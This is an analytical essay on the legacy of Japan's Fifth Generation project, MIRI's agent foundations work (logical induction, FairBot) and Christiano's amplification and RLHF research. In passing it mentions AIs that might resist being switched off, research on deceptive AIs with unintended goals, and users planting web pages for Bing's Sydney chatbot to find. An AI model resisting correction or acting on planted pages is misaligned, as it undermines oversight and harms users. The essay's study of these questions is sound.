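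If the project's only benefit was the roughly 30 moves to universities, each move cost nearly $14 million. Spread over all 590 people who worked on the project in its tenth year, the cost is about $700,000 each. The money also paid for research and machines, so these figures aren't the cost of training. But anyone who gives up on the research and machines, and defends the project by its people alone, has to weigh the full cost against that one benefit, and doctorates cost much less per person.

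Claims about national capacity are even vaguer, because "capacity" can mean almost anything. JIPDEC's version, a leading role for Japan in computer technology, can at least be checked. A decade later, ICOT was moving its software to Unix, an American operating system, and the first speeds it published were for American workstations.

The best reply to all this comes from economists. In *Japanese Research Consortia*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997) used firm-level data to study government-sponsored consortia in which Japanese companies did research together. Firms that took part frequently spent more on research and got more out of it, even after the analysis allowed for more productive firms joining more consortia. Part of the gain came from knowledge that passed between members. Later research found that consortia did best when they concentrated on basic research, as ICOT did. If that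 pattern held for the Fifth Generation, its companies learned things from one another that they would not have learned separately, which is a real answer to the substitute test.

But the study covers many consortia, so it can't show that this one was among the good ones. It is also better evidence for forming a consortium than for this one's choice of research topic, since a consortium on conventional parallel computers would have brought the same companies together. Tick himself doubted that creating such networks took a national project of this size. He proposed a permanent institute of computer science, open to company trainees and foreign visitors, which he thought would have all of ICOT's good effects without the pressure to deliver advanced products by a deadline.

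### What MITI could have known

The decision to start in 1982 was better than the outcome suggests. American companies were then selling special computers for Lisp, the main language of AI research, so special hardware for reasoning was not eccentric. Parallel computing was also clearly going to matter. But the planners had no good grounds for their list of applications. They admitted in their own report that language research had not got beyond small vocabularies and narrow subjects, and that translation had already proved harder than expected.

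The later stages are harder to defend. Several companies were selling fast RISC processors by 1987, so when the project's final stage began in 1989, MITI could have paid ICOT to make KL1 run on ordinary computers. ICOT did this only after the main project had ended. It released the first version about seven months into the two-year follow-on work, whose entire budget was ¥2.6 billion, or about 5% of the main project's cost. ICOT could work this fast partly because its researchers already knew the language well. Even so, most of what outsiders could ever use came from this work, which ICOT might have done several years earlier.

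## MIRI's agent foundations research

Mathematicians at MIRI hoped that logic would help make intelligent computers safe, thirty years after the Fifth Generation planners bet that it would make computers intelligent. The employee who said during the 2025 fundraiser that the MIRI team's ideas had become foundational also called the team "a slam dunk at the time", so he was defending the original decision as well as the contribution. MIRI has changed direction several times, and its best-known admission of failure concerns a different project from the one he praised.

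### Which project failed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed greater intelligence would bring better morals. By about 2003 Yudkowsky had decided this was wrong, and the organisation turned to the problem of giving such an AI acceptable goals, now called alignment. For several years it mostly built a community of people interested in the problem. It started full-time technical research only in 2013.

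That research was agent foundations. MIRI wanted a complete and principled account of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. Its argument was that people who don't understand what they are building will make mistakes, and that even small mistakes in the design of a very capable AI could be catastrophic. The work covered four main problems:

- how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself
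- how it should decide when others can copy it or predict its choices
- how confident it should be in mathematical claims it hasn't had time to check
- how it can trust a successor that is cleverer than itself

In 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to a second project, which it called its "new research directions" and mostly kept secret. Modern neural networks learn by gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments to the weights that Rumelhart and his colleagues made popular. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, hoped to find a basis for AI that didn't rely on this method and would be easier to align. In December 2020 MIRI published his verdict that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort (MIRI, 2020). He didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

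The same update described new public work in the agent foundations tradition, including Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", a way of modelling an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Some readers still thought after reading it that MIRI was giving up on agent foundations, and an employee explained that MIRI was only scaling back the 2017 directions.

The third change came in 2023, when MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, a ​shift it announced early in 2024. Its leaders explained that they had less hope than before of anyone finding a technical solution in time, and that the public and politicians were more receptive than they had expected. They planned to continue some alignment research.

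The employee's other example, the push of "2020/2021" that came to essentially nothing, was most likely the last phase of the 2017 project. It can't have been agent foundations, because he listed the two separately. He described an ambitious effort involving many people, which fits 2020, when MIRI's team was at its largest. Some staff were still trying to rescue the project at the end of that year. But MIRI gave this research only small-scale support in 2021 and 2022, so he may have meant some later experiment.

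Even so, agent foundations has so far failed by its own aims. Nobody has produced the complete account of reasoning and decision that the agenda called for, and MIRI wrote in 2024 that the field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI". A defender could call the work unfinished, since some researchers are still doing it, but MIRI wanted the theory to be ready before smarter-than-human AI arrived. Its leaders now think the theory is very unlikely to be ready in time unless governments halt AI development.

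### A betting market for mathematics

The programme's best-known result is about the third problem on the list. The definition of pi already settles whether the digit at position 10¹⁰⁰ is a 7, so ordinary probability theory requires a rational reasoner to give that claim a probability of either 0 or 1. But nobody can calculate that digit, and a sensible person would say the probability is one in ten. Probability theory doesn't allow this answer, because it assumes that reasoners already know every logical consequence of what they believe.

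*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and four colleagues, treats a reasoner's probabilities for mathematical sentences as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and the reasoner sets a price for every share each day. A theorem-proving program slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. A trader is any program that buys and sells at the reasoner's prices and chooses its trades reasonably quickly, which usually means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

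*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the logical induction criterion, which a market meets if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit.

This one condition rules out many kinds of bad reasoning. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing some sentence at 0.5 and its negation at 0.4. A trader can buy one share of each for 0.9. Exactly one of them will pay 1, so the trader gains 0.1 a day at no risk, and after 1,000 days it is 100 ahead. To avoid this, the two prices must come to add up to 1. Or suppose the reasoner prices "this digit is a 7" at 0.3 for a long series of remote digits of pi. A trader who sells one share of each gains on average

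0.3 − (1/10 × 1) = 0.2 per share,

provided that it waits for old bets to be settled before it places too many new ones. The price therefore has to fall towards 0.1, unless some fast program can predict the digits better than that. Nobody had to write "be consistent" or "use base rates" into the definition, since both follow from the rule against being exploited. *Logical Induction* derives a whole list of such properties.

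The paper also proves that a computable method can meet the criterion. For any single trader, there are prices at which it won't trade. For example, if a trader buys below 0.6 and sells above 0.6, the reasoner can set the price at 0.6. Each day, the method adds a few more traders from a list of all possible traders and combines the orders of all those added so far into the orders of one "supertrader". It then looks for prices at which the supertrader can't gain.

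Logical induction has two large limitations. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, so they don't show how good its probabilities are on a given day, and it is far too slow to use on any interesting problem. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* itself describes logical induction as a partial solution.

Soares explained in 2017 how work on logical uncertainty was meant to help with alignment. Any realistic AI would have to reason about things it had no time to work out, and he thought people would need to understand that reasoning to check that the AI was pursuing the goals they intended. He compared the hoped-for theory to Bayesian probability, which people who build learning systems use without following it exactly. MIRI did not have a particular disaster in mind that would happen if programmers lacked such a theory.

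### Cooperation by proof

The other result that defenders often cite concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For example, both might get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. A player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each in a single round.

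The situation changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. One could write a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies would get 2 each, and neither programmer would gain by switching programs. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this is fragile. If somebody adds a comment to one copy, the two programs defect against each other, even though comments don't affect how a program runs.

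*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) presents a better program, FairBot. It searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard system of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only true things, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks like two people at a door who each insist that the other go first. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter. Write Prov(X) for "PA proves X". Löb's theorem is:

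if PA proves "Prov(X) → X", then PA proves X.

Let X be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA proves X, then FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes X true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "Prov(X) → X". By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves X. Both programs find that proof and cooperate.

It can seem as if this conjures a proof out of nothing. The trick is a self-referring sentence L, defined as "if PA proves L, then X". PA can reason as follows:

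1. Suppose PA proves L. PA can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L. Together with L, this gives a proof of X. So Prov(L) → Prov(X).
2. By assumption, Prov(X) → X. So Prov(L) → X.
3. But the statement in step 2 is L itself, so PA has now proved L.
4. Since PA has proved L, it can confirm Prov(L), and step 2 then gives X.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everybody, when it could safely defect and take the 3. The paper's PrudentBot corrects this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates. Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs, but Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, showed that two FairBots that search only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high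 enough.

MIRI had two reasons to care about this. First, advanced AIs might be able to inspect one another or predict one another well, and ordinary decision theory leads to poor decisions in such cases. Second, Löb's theorem, which makes two FairBots cooperate, also makes it hard for an AI to trust a copy of its own reasoning, and this was an obstacle to MIRI's fourth problem. An AI building a successor would ideally verify that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same axioms, the AI must prove "Prov(X) → X" for every sentence X, but by Löb's theorem a consistent system can do that only for sentences it can already prove.

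### What reviewers thought in 2016 and 2017

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in 2016 and published its conclusions. Legacy claims usually have to be judged with hindsight, but this review is a detailed assessment from the time. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy, four about logical uncertainty and one about how a system can reason about computations like its own. Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student for reviews. Daniel Dewey, who ran its work on AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

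The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one thought relatively few computer scientists could have written the paper he or she reviewed, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. The advisers compared the five results, taken together, to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. That is unflattering for an organisation that spent $1.65 million in 2015, though the five results were not its whole output.

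The advisers were just as doubtful about the work's relevance. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Ten years later, the leading AI systems all use deep learning, so the forecast they made while the question was still open looks good.

The review had gaps, however. It didn't cover the work on Löbian cooperation, which was too old and which one of the advisers, Paul Christiano, had helped write. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked for confidentiality. MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. That may well have been true, but it means poor reviews could hardly have counted against the research.

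Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations", and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. Few of its reasons for funding MIRI concerned the theorems it had reviewed. It credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth when almost nobody else did, and expected the grant to bring more technical people into the field. It also wasn't sure that its reviewers were right, because Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic.

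In 2017, Dewey published an estimate that a mature version of the research had about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, given the other alignment research being done, and would have about a 20% chance if there were little other research. He had looked for cases where a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system, and found none. The nearest precedent was AIXI, a definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished researchers told him it had inspired them, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI promised. He thought training AI on human judgements was more promising.

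He also took the other side seriously, because basic science has an outstanding record of discovering truths that nobody could have predicted, and because he thought MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance for philosophy, although few philosophers had taken it up. Soares replied that the right comparisons were Shannon's theory of information and Turing's theory of computation. Both comparisons have a selection problem, because the elegant theories of that period that led nowhere have mostly been forgotten.

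In October 2017 Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years, mainly because a machine learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. Open Philanthropy had never found anyone so well qualified who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. It was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a much stronger case that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It later added $2,652,500 over two years.

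MIRI had moved much of its effort to the secret new directions earlier in 2017. Because the grant was for general support, a good review of logical induction helped pay for the project that Soares later said had largely failed.

### The dispute over the legacy

The employee gave no examples when he praised the team's ideas. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind engineer who now works on agent foundations, made a fuller case in 2026. He argues that great science comes from new concepts, which are hard to judge when they first appear, and that agent foundations is the only part of alignment research that consistently looks for them. When a commenter objected that intelligence is probably too messy for theories like those of physics, he asked whether anybody would have expected F = ma before Newton, suggesting that a subject can look messy simply because nobody understands it yet.

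This is a good reason not to dismiss such research in advance. But it applies equally to any ambitious theory of a confusing subject, including the many that failed, so it doesn't show that this one is on the right track. Ngo is more careful than the employee about the results. He thinks Löbian cooperation contains a very deep insight, but concedes that nobody has built on it in a way that makes the depth obvious. He also says a logic professor told him that a 2013 MIRI paper, on how a system can assign probabilities to its own statements about truth, belongs in every logic textbook. If other logicians agree, the paper would be a real contribution to logic, though not to AI safety.

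Ngo admits that he could be accused of promoting his own field. He also says he was fairly dismissive of agent foundations during his first five years in AI safety, which makes his praise somewhat more convincing than a lifelong supporter's.

One of the people who disagreed with him had worked on these questions very early, and by his account the Löbian cooperation paper cites him for its main result. He wrote that agent foundations doesn't have "much connection to the alignment of AIs that are being developed now". He finds it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, but dislikes seeing it oversold. His criticism deserves more weight than the employee's remark, which appeared under a request for money, because he understands the mathematics and had more reason than most to praise the research.

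Wei Dai, who did some of the early work on decision theory, criticised MIRI's strategy rather than its theorems. He objected to Ngo's picture of the early community as unusually clear-sighted. He pointed out that for years MIRI had planned to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with a small team that might have included only one philosopher, and argued that more money from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have funded that plan. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai cited statements from about 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and what a former employee had told him. He also acknowledged that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited kind of AI. It seems well established that MIRI had the plan in 2013, but less certain that it still did in 2016.

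Dai's criticism matters for the legacy claim because it concerns the purpose of the theorems. MIRI originally planned agent foundations as the first step towards a machine it would build itself. People who now describe the work as an attempt to clear up confusion about agency have given it a more modest aim that is much easier to meet.

### Who uses the results now

Löbian cooperation passes the path test within a small area of game theory. People outside MIRI still use the theorem twelve years after it appeared. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) studies how different programs of this kind fare against each other. It cites Critch's version of the theorem, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published in 2019, and a 2022 paper he wrote with Michael Dennis and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites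 mathematicians to work on the subject, uses FairBot as an example and reports that a computer has checked the argument.

However, the idea of programs that read each other's code is older than MIRI's work. Preston McAfee wrote about it in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and Moshe Tennenholtz later defined the equilibrium that such programs can reach. The 2014 paper added cooperation between programs that aren't identical. Somebody else might have found the link to Löb's theorem, but there is no sign that anyone was close.

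Logical induction probably came earlier than it would have without MIRI, because very few other people were working on the problem in that form. But as Bostrom argued, the value of having a result early depends on somebody needing it in the meantime, and the main users so far have been MIRI's own researchers and their associates. For example, Abram Demski listed the essay "Radical Probabilism" among his highlights for MIRI in 2020, and said that one could see it as merely an explanation of logical induction.

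Work on current AI models doesn't appear to depend on either theorem. FairBot has to prove what its opponent will do, and nobody knows how to prove much of interest about the behaviour of a large language model, which depends on billions of learned numbers. Companies train these models by gradient descent on text and human feedback, without using a logical inductor at any step. Ngo had every reason to mention an application to current models but didn't offer one. *Math for AI safety* introduces Löbian cooperation under the question of when AI agents cooperate, which may become a practical matter as companies let AI agents deal with one another. But an invitation to work on a subject shows only that people hope it will be useful.

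MIRI's terminology has spread more widely than its theorems. According to Dewey, by 2017 researchers and students at Russell's centre in Berkeley were publishing papers on "corrigibility", the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, and Russell had made the alignment of an AI's values with people's a central theme of his work. Dewey contrasted this with the lack of interest in MIRI's mathematics. He was a sceptic writing eight years before the fundraiser, so his account is good independent evidence that some of MIRI's ideas spread.

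It supports a narrower claim than the employee's, though. Dewey counted corrigibility as a separate topic from the mathematical core of the agenda, and the concept doesn't need logical induction or Löb's theorem. Someone who had read none of the proofs could still ask whether an AI would resist being switched off. Without MIRI, researchers would probably have reached the same question under another name once their systems became capable enough for it to matter. MIRI's credit is for raising it some years earlier, at a time when Russell's group could take it up. (Whether its predictions about AI behaviour have come true is a separate matter.)

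MIRI staff have used "agent foundations" loosely, to mean the four original problems, a later list of puzzles about agents that are part of their environment, and a general way of thinking about alignment. Under the broadest meaning, a defender can count almost any idea from MIRI as a success of the programme. In the 2026 discussion, one commenter credited theoretical research with the field's ideas about deception and about AIs that learn goals their makers didn't intend, but wondered whether "agent foundations" was the right name for that research. These ideas are influential, but Evan Hubinger, who did much to develop them while at MIRI, was writing about systems trained by machine learning.

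### Harm, cost and the original decision

Ngo also defends MIRI's plan by arguing that it "failed gracefully". The first step was to understand agency before spending a lot of money and computing power on systems that nobody understood, and when that step failed, the result was some unused mathematics. In *What just happened?*, he contrasts MIRI with other alignment researchers, who he says played a major role in making AI more capable. Another commenter wrote that MIRI's attempt at least hadn't made the world's situation significantly worse.

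MIRI deserves credit on the cost test, which includes harm, because it is hard to see how logical induction or FairBot could have hurt anyone or sped up the race to build powerful AI. But the plan failed harmlessly only because it failed at the first step. If the theory had worked, a small team would have tried to build a self-improving AI, which by MIRI's own arguments was extremely dangerous. The defence also covers only the theorems. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel at an event MIRI co-hosted in about 2010, and Thiel's fund became an early backer. That introduction may have affected the course of AI more than all of MIRI's mathematics.

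The money involved was small. If MIRI's spending in 2013 and 2014 was no higher than in 2015, and it spent the $2 million it expected at most in 2016, the four years in which agent foundations was its main focus cost

3 × $1.65 million + $2 million ≈ $7 million.

The $7 million is about a sixtieth of what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation, and it covers everything else MIRI did as well. For that money, some influential vocabulary and a few results that logicians and game theorists still use are a respectable research return, but a poor one if the aim was to prevent a catastrophe. So far, nobody can show a good return on that aim.

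Ngo thinks Open Philanthropy should have given MIRI far more. He objects that it judged the research by the standards of academics who didn't yet take the danger seriously, and that in 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, eight times MIRI's grant. He is right that the professors might have missed the point, but the four advisers did take the danger seriously, and Dewey gave their opinion more weight than anyone else's. Ngo also argues that MIRI's early warnings should have persuaded funders that it understood the problem deeply. The warnings were a reason to trust MIRI's judgement about the danger, and Dewey counted them in its favour, but they were much weaker evidence that proving theorems about ideal agents would remove the danger.

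A modest grant was reasonable given what people knew in 2016. Hardly anyone else was working on the problem, nobody knew which approach would succeed, and even a 10% chance of significant help was worth a few million dollars to a funder who thought the stakes were enormous. The case for the programme was not clear-cut, however, since well-informed people who shared its aims spent months examining it and came away doubtful. A much larger grant in 2017 would not have produced many more theorems, because MIRI was by then putting much of its effort into the new directions, and the extra money would probably have gone there.

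## Iterated amplification and training from human feedback

Paul Christiano, the most optimistic of Open Philanthropy's advisers on MIRI's agent foundations research, was pursuing a different approach. He expected companies to build powerful AI with ordinary machine learning, and looked for ways to make such systems safe. He wanted to start by training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, a method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He then hoped to use iterated amplification to extend this to tasks that people can't judge. Iterated amplification stalled, while OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT. Christiano thinks his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. His critics object that RLHF brought it much closer than that.

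### Splitting a question into parts

To train an AI system, people need some way to tell its good answers from its bad ones. This is easy in chess, but nobody can look at an economic policy and see whether it is a good one. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification for such tasks. It works like this:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones. "Should the city build a tram line?" might become questions about passengers, costs and buses.
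2. Copies of an AI model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains on the result, so that it learns to give in one go the answer that the person and the copies reached together.
5. The improved model becomes the new assistant, and the process starts again.

At first the model answers at random, so the person does all the work and the model learns to imitate one person working alone. Suppose the person always asks the model ten easier questions and the model imitates perfectly. After the next round the model does the work of 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 people, then of 1 + 10 × 11 = 111, then of 1,111. The person with the model's help is always somewhat more capable than the model alone, so the model always has something left to learn.

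The method needs no separate measure of success, because how the person splits questions and combines answers determines what counts as a good answer. Yudkowsky objected that this hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the copies, and Ngo broadly agrees in *What just happened?*. Each copy might be harmless while the whole system pursues something that nobody intended.

AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving worked on at OpenAI, is closely related to amplification. Two AI systems defend opposing answers in front of a human judge. If one claims that the tram line will pay for itself, the other can attack the weakest part of the case, perhaps the passenger forecast, and the argument narrows until it reaches something the judge can check. Both methods use AI to help a person with the smaller questions within a larger one. In amplification, independent copies of the AI answer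 those questions, whereas a debater answers them while defending its side. Debate therefore relies on false claims being easier to expose than to defend.

### The question-splitting experiments

The 2018 paper tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question rather than tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm split the questions, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their results did not show whether people can split interesting real questions.

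Ought, a nonprofit in San Francisco, took up that question with human participants. In one set of experiments, programmers each worked on a problem for about ten minutes and left only their code and notes for the next person. In another, people who each saw only a small piece of a text judged arguments about it. The experiments were small and ended without showing whether question-splitting works, so they didn't rule out a path. In 2020, with the question still open, Ought was turning to Elicit, an AI tool that helps researchers search and summarise papers. Elicit became a separate company in 2023.

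OpenAI came closest to a realistic test in 2021, when it trained a model to summarise parts of a book and then to summarise the summaries. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, gives one reason progress was slow. He had expected debate and question-splitting to start working in an interesting way on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. He now thinks he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about a hundred.

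Models are now much larger, but amplification has not returned as a distinct training method. Ngo wrote in August 2026 that RLHF was supposed to lead to a "next thing" and that, to a first approximation, it never came. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to study the problem in a more principled way, and neither made much progress. He considers debate the only approach of this kind with substantial theoretical results, though he had not yet evaluated them. Irving has since moved to the British government's AI Security Institute, where he was still publishing theoretical work on debate in 2025. Anthropic has a team for "scalable oversight", the general name for supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge unaided. By Ngo's account, though, the company mostly has other AI models do the checking, without a principled method for people to verify it.

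Amplification influenced how people in AI safety thought. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses amplification's basic framework for many of its proposals. Amplification's influence on today's products is less clear. Some companies train models on the results of the models' own longer reasoning, which looks a little like amplification. But the 2018 paper described amplification as very similar to the method behind AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by imitating the results of its own search, so the companies could have taken the idea from AlphaZero instead.

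### Learning from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to do whatever earns a high reward. This works well when programmers can write the reward down, as with the score in a video game, but nobody has a formula for how well an egg is scrambled. People could reward the system by hand, but it may need thousands of hours of practice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by training a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would like.

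A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each clip a score, R₁ or R₂, and the scores imply a probability that the person will prefer the first clip:

probability = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If two clips score 2 and 1, the probability that the person prefers the first is about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, as with chess ratings. After each choice, training adjusts the reward model to make that choice more probable. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. Meanwhile, the system practises on its own to increase its score from the reward model. People keep comparing new clips because the system would otherwise find behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

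The contractors who made the comparisons spent between half an hour and five hours on each task and saw less than 1% of what the system did. Their feedback was enough for the system to learn most of the video games and simulated robot tasks in the study without access to the real score. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback.

Christiano and colleagues made clear that the basic idea was not new. They followed the approach of Riad Akrour's group in 2012 and 2014, collected comparisons in much the same way as Aaron Wilson's group in 2012, and used a formula that goes back to 1952. They described their contribution as making the method work with deep neural networks on far more complicated tasks. Deep networks had learned to play these video games well only a couple of years before, so the team was not many years ahead of anyone else. RLHF in some form would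 clearly have existed without Christiano, though it is less clear who would have applied it to language models, and when.

### Which model the small one beat

The path from the 2017 paper to commercial chatbots is easy to follow. Irving's team at OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019, and Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind. Some of its members then began adapting the method for products. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) presented the result, InstructGPT. Christiano and Jan Leike worked on both the 2017 and 2022 papers.

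GPT-3 had learned only to continue text from the internet, so it might respond to a request for a story with more requests for stories. To make it follow instructions, OpenAI had contractors write good answers to various prompts and trained the model to imitate them, which is called supervised training. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, up to nine, which gives 36 comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised version. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation that GPT-3 itself had needed.

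The best-known result is that contractors preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues report several comparisons, which are easy to confuse:

| InstructGPT's size | Rival, with 175 billion parameters | How often contractors preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | Plain GPT-3 | More often than not |
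| 175 billion | Plain GPT-3 | 85% |
| 175 billion | GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| 175 billion | GPT-3 after supervised training | 73% |

The small model therefore beat a GPT-3 that had not been trained on human answers. Ngo cites this result as evidence that supervised training alone would not have been enough for ChatGPT, but he wrongly adds in brackets that the large model had received supervised training. The mistake is understandable, because the chart he relies on measures every model against a supervised one. The small InstructGPT had received both supervised training and reinforcement learning, and plain GPT-3 had received neither, so we can't tell from the comparison which of the two helped.

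The relevant row of the table is the last one, and it still gives Ngo some support. With size held equal, contractors preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning about three times out of four. That is some evidence against Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well. But a preference rate measures how often people prefer an answer, not by how much, so a model whose answers are always slightly better could win every time. The winning model had also learned from extra human data, the rankings, and OpenAI could have spent the same money on more written answers instead. Beth Barnes, whom Ngo mentions in a footnote, suspects that InstructGPT's advantage is partly an artefact of training it to please these same contractors. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate, which partly addresses her concern.

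### Chatbots without RLHF

Christiano wrote *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* two months after ChatGPT appeared. In the comments, he argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only by supervised learning on good dialogues. He thought it mattered because it let anyone talk to a language model, and people had not noticed how good these models had become. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this baffling. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had never had such an effect.

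Habryka's version is too simple, since the model behind ChatGPT was considerably stronger than the original GPT-3. A fairer comparison is between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two later models that OpenAI sold to programmers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a reward model only for text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better on the day it was released. Another thought ChatGPT was only about as good as text-davinci-003, and found it more annoying, with a worse interface. OpenAI may have made other changes between the two models, so comparing them may not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

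The older model also used a kind of human feedback. OpenAI had trained it to imitate the answers from its models that people rated highest, which one participant in the discussion counted as a form of reinforcement learning. If a company can get most of the benefit this way, the specific 2017 method deserves less credit, but the broader idea of training on people's ratings deserves about as much as before.

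Habryka's best evidence came a few weeks later from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies to users. He thought it showed what a company gets without RLHF, and called it "economically unviable". But he was relying on a guess by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that Microsoft had not used RLHF. Another participant replied that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. It repeated itself a lot, unlike text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, neither of which had RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find. By 2026 Ngo was stating as fact that Sydney had no RLHF.

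The most convincing suggestion in the discussion was that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but does more to reduce how often it gives bad ones. Someone who asks for five drafts and picks the best will hardly notice the difference, but a company offering a chatbot to millions of people has to worry about its worst replies, and RLHF probably mattered a lot for that purpose. Christiano's "very similar" therefore looks too strong, though an OpenAI chatbot with careful supervised training would surely still have attracted many users.

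### Who else would have done it

Christiano also argues that somebody else would have used RLHF as soon as it mattered commercially. John Schulman, whose team Christiano believes built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success. A commenter on Ngo's post made the more general point in 2026 that AI companies have every reason to fix problems they can see, and a rude or useless chatbot is a highly visible problem.

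Habryka replied that no company outside Christiano's circle had done it. Anthropic had, but many of its staff came from OpenAI. Schulman was sympathetic to AI safety, and Habryka thought he might have held back if Christiano had asked him to. The same pattern held at DeepMind. According to *What just happened?*, Irving led the work on a chatbot called Sparrow there after he arrived from OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but he later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

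Hassabis's doubts are good evidence that DeepMind was not about to do this on its own. They are weaker evidence of what would have happened once a rival had a popular chatbot, or once customers complained about one. The method was already published, it was cheap, and older versions existed. A fair guess is that without Christiano and his colleagues, companies would have started using something like RLHF a year or two later and made do with supervised training in the meantime.

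Christiano and Habryka also tried to put numbers on the acceleration. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had led to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano called this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was counting total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which makes the increase only 2% to 5%. He then estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building such AI. He also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies at least

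½ × (8 to 16 weeks) = 4 to 8 weeks.

Christiano's estimate of a "few days" is for his own part in RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Both men said they were guessing.

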